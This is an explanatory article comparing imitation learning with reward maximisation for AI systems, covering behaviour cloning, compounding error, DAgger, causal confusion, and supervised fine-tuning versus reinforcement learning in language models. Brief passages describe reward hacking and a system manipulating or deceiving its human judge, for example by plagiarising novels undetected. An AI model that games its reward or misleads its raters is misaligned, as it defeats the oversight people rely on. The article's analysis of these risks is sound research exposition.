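# Mimicry and maximisation: two ways for an AI system to learn from human examples

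## What is the difference between copying examples and maximising a score?

Machine learning builds computer systems whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. For tasks that people already do, such as driving, translating or answering questions, the data often include examples of people doing them. A developer can use these examples in two ways. In mimicry, or imitation, the developer trains the system to do what the person would have done. This fails when the system cannot do what the person did. In maximisation, the developer trains the system to get the highest score on some objective, whatever behaviour earns that score. The examples serve at most to define the score or to give training a starting point, and the method fails when the score differs from what people want. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the two strategies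 in blog posts of about 2015 and 2016, which the website Arbital also carried.

### The two objectives

A driver makes the trip home from work every evening for a month while a computer logs the images from the car's cameras and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. The logged trips are the learner's training data. Each one is a demonstration, which is a recorded example of someone doing the task. The camera images at a given moment are the state, $s$, and the driver's response is the action, $a$. Training produces a policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.

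The simplest form of mimicry is behaviour cloning, which CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, also explains with a car. A model learns to predict the driver's action from the sensor readings, and the car then carries out the predictions. Training lowers a "loss", a number that measures how badly the model predicts. *LM-GRASP* (2026) defines the loss as an average over the recorded pairs of state and action. For $N$ recorded moments, that comes to

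$$\mathrm{Loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

with $s_i$ and $a_i$ standing for the state and the driver's action at moment $i$. For every recorded moment, one looks up the probability that the policy gave to the action the driver took, takes its logarithm, averages, and flips the sign. The more probability the policy puts on what the driver did, the lower the loss. The demonstrator need not be a person: in *LM-GRASP* it is a search program that puts jobs in order, and the model learns to place the next job as the program would.

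Maximisation needs a reward, a number that grades behaviour. For the drive home it might be a point for arriving, minus something for each minute on the road and a great deal for a collision. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to raise such a number. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

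where $\tau$ is a whole trip, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The average here runs over trips that the policy itself produces, whereas the behaviour cloning loss averages over trips that the driver made. A behaviour cloning system can therefore learn without ever touching the wheel. A reinforcement learner has to drive, at least in a simulator.

Copying a driver and maximising a score can lead to different behaviour at a traffic light. Suppose that the driver, meeting the light at amber, brakes nine times in ten and otherwise drives on. For a policy that brakes with probability $q$, the cloning loss is $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and reaches its minimum of 0.325 at $q = 0.9$, so the best copy brakes as often as the driver does. Now suppose that braking earns an average reward of 1 and driving on earns 0.8. The expected reward is $0.8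 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy always brakes. If the designer gives a little more weight to arriving early, so that driving on earns 1.1, the best policy never brakes. The expected reward doesn't depend on how often the driver braked, and a small change in the rewards can move the best policy from one extreme to the other.

The two training procedures are more similar than their formulas suggest. Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, let the policy act and compute an "advantage" for each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. They then raise or lower the action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that training on examples is the special case in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and every advantage equals 1. Behaviour cloning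 therefore treats all recorded actions as equally worth repeating, including the driver's mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the right action in a state can be inferred from the data.

So the cloning loss contains no information about why the driver did anything. It does not include the driver's destination or mark some choices as better than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, adds that copying gives no instruction for situations that match no example. It also distinguishes what people can demonstrate from what they can only judge. A passenger who has never held a licence cannot demonstrate good driving but can still tell a smooth ride from a rough one, and that judgement could serve as a reward.

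The reinforcement learning objective $J$ does not describe how to drive, so the learner has to find a method by trying things. $J$ also omits anything that the designer left out of $R$. If the reward counts only minutes and collisions, a manoeuvre that terrifies a cyclist does not lower the reward. Exploiting a gap of this kind is called reward hacking.

### KL divergence, in both orders

Saying how good a copy is requires a measure of how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

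$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

One draws outcomes from $P$ and averages the logarithm of how much likelier they are under $P$ than under $Q$. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer. With the driver at the amber light, who brakes with probability 0.9, the values are these:

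| Learner's policy | KL(driver ‖ learner) | KL(learner ‖ driver) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes 90% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes 50% of the time | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| Always brakes | infinite | 0.105 |

The last row matters most. In the first order, the average is taken over what the driver does. One time in ten, the driver does something to which the learner assigns zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. In the second order, the average is taken over what the learner does. The learner only brakes, which is normal for this driver, so the divergence is small.

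The result reverses if the driver always brakes and the learner drives on one time in ten. KL(driver ‖ learner) is then only 0.105, while KL(learner ‖ driver) is infinite, because the learner sometimes does what the driver never does. The first order, called forward KL, penalises a learner for leaving out part of the demonstrator's behaviour, while the second, reverse KL, penalises it for adding behaviour the demonstrator never shows. Reverse KL is therefore more useful to a designer whose main worry is that the system will do something no person would do.

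Behaviour cloning minimises the first divergence, KL(driver ‖ learner). Its loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on how unpredictable the driver is. At $q = 0.5$, the loss of 0.693 is the 0.368 in the table plus the unavoidable 0.325. The order of driver and learner in the divergence affects which policy is best only when the learner cannot match the driver exactly, because otherwise both divergences reach zero at the same policy.

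### Using examples to define a score

Maximisation can also use the examples. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano distinguishes two levels, outcomes and actions, at which a developer can turn "do as this person does" into something to maximise.

At the level of outcomes, the system infers from the demonstrations what the person was trying to achieve and then pursues that goal. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that scores the demonstrator's behaviour at least as highly as any alternative. The system might infer from a month of trips home that the driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, and then take a road the driver never took. CeSIA gives the example of a backflip, which people, dogs and robots all perform differently. A learner that has inferred the goal can adapt the movement to its own body.

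The inference is uncertain, however, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no alternative scores higher. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, credit work from 2008 with making the problem well posed through a maximum entropy criterion, which roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. They also report that inverse reinforcement learning brought autonomous helicopters to human-level control. But they caution that the method assumes demonstrators are optimising some reward function, when people are often irrational or badly informed.

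At the level of actions, a rater scores each action for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour, and the system maximises the score without anyone inferring a goal. In the car, an instructor in the passenger seat would mark every turn and stop. Taylor and colleagues point to an early version from 2009, the TAMER framework, in which a person evaluates the learner's actions and the learner pursues short-term approval. An odd but successful route home would do well under the inferred goal but might do badly with the instructor. But the quality of the instructor's marks depends on how well the instructor can see what the car is doing.

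Whether a system counts as a mimic depends on what its training rewards, not on which algorithm it uses. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano makes this point about a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which uses reinforcement learning but still aims to reproduce the expert.

### Where each strategy appears in practice

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that mimicry was a dominant way of training AI systems, even though few researchers describe their work as imitation learning. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The mathematics supports his claim, because if the state is a photograph and the action is the label a person gave it, the behaviour cloning loss is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. He named reinforcement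 learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions, and noted that even in Go there was recent work on copying experts. He expected that, as such copying scaled up, it might stop working rather than become dangerous, and that developers would then replace or augment it.

Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are an example of this augmentation. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the terms used above, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so behaviour cloning on whole responses amounts to behaviour cloning token by token.

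Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This is mimicry of the people who wrote the text, although most of them didn't intend it as a demonstration for a machine. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts with good responses. According to *What Broke & Why*, a few thousand examples are enough for the model's output to start resembling them in format and phrasing. The same examples can also be used in the outcome-level approach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning methods that extract both a reward and a policy from them.

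Reinforcement learning then turns the model into a maximiser. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts supervised training, which uses a fixed dataset, with reinforcement learning, which uses responses that the model generated itself. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) lists correctness, clarity and adherence to rules among the qualities that the reward can measure. The reward can come from human raters, from a second model that predicts their ratings, or from an automatic checker, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests. Rating only loosely resembles Christiano's action level, because the rater judges whether a response is good, not whether it matches what a demonstrator would have written. An automatic checker may need no demonstrations.

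The stages depend on one another. *What Broke & Why* reports that its search agent, a model that looks things up with a search tool, needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because without it the model produced nothing well-formed enough to grade.

### Why Christiano wanted the strengths of both

Christiano writes on Arbital that mimicry is appealing because a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does it, will not plan to take over the world unless the user would. Nobody has to specify what counts as harm. But this guarantee holds only for a perfect copy, and Christiano expected most realistic systems to copy imperfectly in any rich domain. His example is a robot that can stack blocks, but only more slowly than its teacher. Maximisation lets such a learner find its own way of doing the task, but without the guarantee.

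Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which Taylor and colleagues date to 19 September 2015, matches the two strategies to different learners. Maximising the user's approval suits a weak learner that is unlikely to fool the user, while mimicry suits a very capable one that can do what the user does. Neither works well for a system that is strong in some respects and weak in others, because it may be able to manipulate a person, which makes the person's score unreliable, without being able to imitate one. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that is supposed to write original novels but plagiarises instead. Its human judge could have trouble spotting the plagiarism even if the system is much less intelligent than the judge.

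Christiano therefore wanted a procedure that would search for a method within the learner's abilities while ruling out behaviour the user would find unacceptable. He listed combining the benefits of imitation and approval among the applications in Arbital's *Reward engineering*. His own attempt at this was "meeting halfway", in which the demonstrator does the task in a way the learner can copy.

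## Which works better when the learner can match its examples?

If a learner can do everything the demonstrator did, a perfect copy would perform as well as the demonstrator without anyone having to write a reward, but training doesn't produce perfect copies. A small copying error can grow once the system acts on its own, and the system can learn the wrong reason for an action. A maximiser practises during training, so it encounters its own mistakes there, but it needs a reliable score and must sometimes succeed before it can improve. In language models, the best-known comparisons favour reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning when a program can check the answers. At least part of that advantage comes from practice rather than the reward, and a mimic can also practise.

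### Compounding error

A car trained by cloning learns from images recorded by a careful driver's cameras. The driver kept to the middle of the lane, so almost none of the images show the view from the edge of the road. When the car steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge, receives an image unlike its training data, and becomes more likely to steer wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced this to supervised learning's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions influence which situations it meets next.

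They also bounded the damage. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator met. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, and can spoil up to $T$ steps afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing about a copy that is 99% accurate.

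This is a worst case, but some tasks come fairly close to it. Suppose the car's first mistake puts it in a ditch, where every remaining step has a cost of 1. The car finishes a 100-step trip without a mistake 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and on average it spends about 37 steps in the ditch. On a 10-step trip, it would average about half a step there. Making the trip ten times as long therefore raises the expected cost about seventyfold. If the car instead recovered from each mistake by the next step, the expected cost of the long trip would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

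Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method for getting closer to that lower figure. It is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The demonstrator then goes through the situations that the policy reached and labels each one with the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the old data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The car that drifted to the edge of the road now has examples of how to steer back. The guarantee becomes

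$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in situations from the learner's own runs, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, a 1% error over 100 steps costs about 1, plus the remainder. But if the demonstrator can't get the car out of the ditch either, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

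Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person supplied the steering and the kart could fall off the track. Plain cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of labelling. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, since the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger also fixed this problem. In handwriting recognition, where the only input that depends on the learner is its guess at the previous letter, the gain was smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters recognised correctly.

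For years researchers took the quadratic cost as a basic weakness of plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often avoidable. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, and assumed that some policy open to the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the learner's shortfall from the demonstrator is then at most

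$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the most that a whole run can gain or lose. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task. The earlier analysis of cloning had an additional factor of $T$.

Both results are correct, but they start from different quantities. Ross and Bagnell start from the error per step, while Foster and colleagues start from the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. The shortfall is at most $R$ times that probability. If the car departs from the driver's behaviour on 1% of trips, the shortfall over 100 steps is at most 1. A car that errs independently at 1% of steps departs on 63% of such trips. The logarithmic loss controls the probability of departing anywhere in a trip, and longer trips supply more data about the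 same parameters, so the error per step falls as trips get longer.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that queries the demonstrator, including DAgger, can do better in general. In their tests on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

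These assumptions are hard to meet when the demonstrator is a person. A driver who brakes at amber nine times in ten does not always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues showed that when demonstrators vary like this, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can ask questions. Their main analysis also does not cover misspecification, where no policy available to the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

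### Copied shortcuts

A copy can also match every recorded action for the wrong reason. *CIVIL*, a 2025 paper on robot learning, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Such a policy can grasp the cup in every training example, but it fails when someone moves the bowl.

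Researchers call this causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which identified it as a basic problem for imitation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that the learner receives every input the demonstrator had, but no information about which inputs caused the demonstrator's actions. The learner can reduce the behaviour cloning loss by relying on any input that predicts the action, whether or not that input played a part in the decision.

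A common misleading input is the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It arises when the learner receives a history of recent observations, from which it can work out what the demonstrator has just been doing. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a computer records five moments a second. The driver's action changes only at the last of the 150 moments, when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at 149 of them, or 99.3%, but it never moves off.

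More recordings of the same driver won't help, since the pattern holds in all of them. The usual test on recordings held back from training won't reveal the failure either, since the car would again score 99.3%. The failure shows up only when the car drives itself. A reinforcement learner penalised for each minute on the road would soon lose points by waiting at the green light, and in DAgger the demonstrator would label the stationary car's situation "go".

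In the original remedy, the developer trains policies for many guesses about which inputs matter, then makes targeted interventions to find the right guess. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested this only in fairly simple synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents* notes that the number of guesses grows exponentially. Its own method is simpler because it assumes the previous action is the misleading input, and it needs no further access to the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) used recordings of where people look as a guide to which parts of an image matter.

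Maximisation can also suffer from causal confusion if the score is learned from examples. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which a system learned a reward function from people's comparisons of different runs. The study found causal confusion about the reward even with large numbers of comparisons. A policy that maximises such a reward would pursue the bowl more efficiently.

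### Can a copy surpass its demonstrator?

The guarantees above measure the learner against the demonstrator, so even a learner that copies without error is guaranteed only to be about as good as the person it copied. The usual example of this limit is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on human games alone, which was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves but worse at winning.

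Go suits maximisation unusually well. The rules settle who won, so the score measures exactly what the designers wanted, and a program can play millions of games at no risk. Few human tasks have both features. AlphaGo Zero also relied on a good deal of imitation. At each position, the program used its network to search through possible continuations, and this search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices. In effect, the network was copying a version of itself with more time to think, and that version improved as the network did.

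Christiano has proposed something similar for tasks without a clear winner. In his scheme, iterated amplification, the demonstrator is a person who can consult copies of the current AI system. The person breaks a hard question into parts, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it gives better help in the next round. Its ability is now limited by what a person can do with its help, and that limit rises each round. Whether the limit keeps rising is uncertain, because that depends on hard questions dividing into easier ones and on each round adding more ability than errors in imitation take away.

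A copy can also surpass its demonstrators by averaging out their individual mistakes. Suppose many drivers contribute to the log, and at a confusing junction each of them takes the correct exit 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of several wrong ones. The best copy under the behaviour cloning loss reproduces this mixture, so it is also correct 60% of the time. But if a developer sets the system to always take its most probable action, it will take the correct exit every time, which none of the drivers did. Averaging can't produce a route that no driver took, and it only helps when the drivers make different mistakes. If 60% of them share a misconception about the junction, the same setting makes the car take the wrong exit every time.

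### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because a developer can continue training the same model in either way. In the best-known experiment, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. They gave it some supervised fine-tuning, then trained one copy with more supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

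They used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through real city streets. Each had a rule that the experimenters could change after training. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The results under the changed rules were these:

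| Task | Starting point | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of single steps that were correct. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than its starting point every time. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% looks much like the case of the robot and the bowl. It is what one would expect if the model had learned to give compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. All its examples contained compass directions, so they didn't distinguish following the stated rule from always answering with a compass direction.

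Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked but kept the rules the same. When they trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on other cities, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

Besides a different objective, the reinforcement learner had a checking program that marked each answer right or wrong and returned comments, after which the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one round of checking in the text card game, the gain under changed rules was 0.48 percentage points. With ten rounds and the same amount of computation, it was 5.99. So the feedback accounts for a good part of the benefit in that game. The supervised examples also covered only one version of each rule, which encourages memorisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there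 is a generalisation gap but tries to close it by filtering the examples, without changing the objective. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

### What maximisation needs first

Chu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the card game without supervised fine-tuning first, and no run improved. The untuned model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. Starting from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning didn't work either. That model kept answering by the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under a changed rule.

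The arithmetic of a common algorithm explains why early success matters. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a checker gives each attempt a reward. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, write the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts, the number that Tiwari and colleagues use, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in the group. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance, so it would learn nothing from about 98 problems in 100.

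Mimicry has no such requirement. The behaviour cloning loss is 6.9 when the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.001, and 2.3 when it gives it 0.1, so the pressure to change is greatest where the model is least likely to take the demonstrated action. Foster and colleagues say that developers often prefer imitation partly because it removes the need to explore.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no worked examples in between. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For a second model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which gave more readable output. Chu and colleagues see no conflict between R1-Zero's improvement and their own failed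 runs, because the two groups started from different models. DeepSeek's pretrained model could already produce some answers that a checker could grade. R1-Zero had also learned from human examples in pretraining, which consisted of predicting text, much of it written by people.

The same dependence appears in training on preferences. Tiwari and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. It worked for many models but failed for those that initially gave the better answers the least probability. They therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on easy problems.

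### The objective or the data?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses a reward and trains on the learner's own attempts, known as on-policy data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two differences in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

They trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared versions that did equally well on the new task. The reinforcement learners kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised versions lost a good deal, especially in mathematics. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A simple function of this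 divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it starts from answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question with correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If it keeps only its correct attempts and learns to reproduce their proportions, it will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence, KL(new ‖ old), is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to perfectly copy a demonstrator who always gives answer B, it is also always right, but it no longer gives answer A, and its divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

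To find out whether the reward or the data was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from outside the model | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference method |
| Answers from the model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct attempts an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones 0, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. So the source of the answers mattered, not whether the model learned from incorrect ones. This contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who credited the incorrect answers.

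Two further tests give good reason to think that forgetting depends on which correct answers the model learns, and not on the objective. In the image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also fine-tuned a fresh model on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the fresh model retained as much of its earlier ability as the model it copied. The tests don't show whether this also explains Chu and colleagues' generalisation results, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that they don't know how the pattern behaves in the largest models.

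The cleanest comparison from 2026, *Learning What to Imitate*, keeps the objective fixed and changes only which model wrote the examples. The learner had 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher, from the same model family, had 8 billion. Each model generated eight solutions to every question in a mathematics set, and the experimenters kept one per question from each model, choosing a correct solution if there was one. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the learner on either its own solutions or the teacher's.

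On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the learner trained on its own solutions was right on 11.1% of attempts, against 8.7% for the learner trained on the teacher's. It also scored higher on a test of general knowledge, 63.3% to 61.0%. But when each learner had 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the one trained on the teacher's solutions solved more of them at least once, 46.7% against 41.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so that difference is one or two problems and would mean little by itself. The learner trained on the teacher's solutions also came out ahead in this comparison on three other sets of mathematics problems, by about one percentage point or less. A plausible reading is that a model's own solutions make it more reliable on problems it can nearly solve already, while a teacher's solutions show it methods it would rarely have tried.

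On-policy distillation tries to get both benefits. The learner writes an answer, and at every token a stronger teacher model supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the version that *Learning What to Imitate* builds on, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\right]$$

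where $y$ is the learner's answer and $c_t$ is the prompt plus everything that the learner has written before token $t$. This is close to DAgger, with a full set of probabilities in place of a single correct action. There is no reward anywhere in it. The learner gets guidance at every token, where a reinforcement learner often gets one number for a whole answer, but it is still aiming at the teacher's behaviour and so inherits the teacher's ceiling.

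In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) present another way to combine a teacher's actions with the learner's own situations on long tasks. They worked with models that fix software bugs, which can take up to 80 turns of reading files, running tests and editing code. They first checked whether compounding error occurs on this task by comparing the histories of runs by cloned models with those of the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept growing.

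In this method, the learner begins a task and the teacher takes over at a random turn. In one case, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. The developers keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, and train the learner only on the teacher's part of each run. A learner with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the test tasks before training, and 39.0% after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary teacher runs. That was 23 more tasks out of 500 than after training on 2,000 ordinary teacher runs, a relative gain of 13%.

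Training the same learner on complete runs of its own made it much worse, even though Lauffer and colleagues kept only successful runs. Unlike a short answer, a successful bug fix of 80 turns can contain many bad turns, and supervised fine-tuning trains the learner to repeat them all. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the evidence in favour of on-policy data. Some of the learners' runs passed the tests despite long stretches of rereading the same files. When Lauffer and colleagues left such runs in the training data for their corrections method, the larger learner's result fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. Including the learner's part of each corrected run lowered it to 31.8%, close to its starting level. The learner benefited from training on the teacher's actions in situations the learner itself had reached.

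The method needs a teacher that can take over in the middle of a task. It also lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because only some of the situations in its training data come from the learner's own behaviour. Those situations become less typical of the learner as training changes it, which may limit their benefit. A small learner trained this way also still performs worse than its teacher. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.8% of the tasks, while its 32-billion-parameter teacher solved 36.4% in the same evaluation.

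## What happens when the learner cannot match its examples?

When a learner can't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, a problem called misspecification, mimicry produces the closest available copy by whatever measure of closeness the developer chose. That copy can be a bad way to do the task. A robot that can't stack blocks as fast as a person may come closest by dropping them every time. A learner that sees less than its teacher copies the average of the teacher's actions, which can amount to wandering at random. Small language models often get worse at mathematics after training on a stronger model's reasoning, although it is unclear how much their size explains this. A model trained at length to state facts it hadn't learned can start giving wrong answers about facts it had.

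### The robot that drops the blocks

In Christiano's example on Arbital, a person shows a robot how to stack some blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also drop the pile in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but none of the demonstrations show this.

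Let $q$ be the share of trials in which the robot drops the pile, so that it stacks slowly in the remaining $1-q$. Christiano claimed that for many natural definitions of the best copy, the best copy drops the pile every time. The arithmetic mostly supports him:

| Measure | Never drops | Drops 5% | Drops 50% | Always drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 0 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
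| KL(robot ‖ person) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
| KL(person ‖ robot), with a floor of 0.001 | 6.71 | 6.51 | 6.40 | 6.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For a good match, the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing should be high, and the other measures should be low. The robot and the person never stack at the same speed, so they match only when both drop the pile. This has probability $0.05q$, where $q$ is the robot's chance of dropping it. KL(robot ‖ person) is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always drops the pile, this KL divergence is $\ln 20$, or about 3.

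The divergence in the other order, which behaviour cloning minimises, is infinite for every $q$ because the robot never produces the three-second stack. A trained model usually gives every action at least a little probability, so the table uses a minimum of 0.001. The divergence is then slightly lower when the robot drops the pile. The person's successes add the same large amount whatever the robot does, so the robot can reduce the divergence only by matching the failures.

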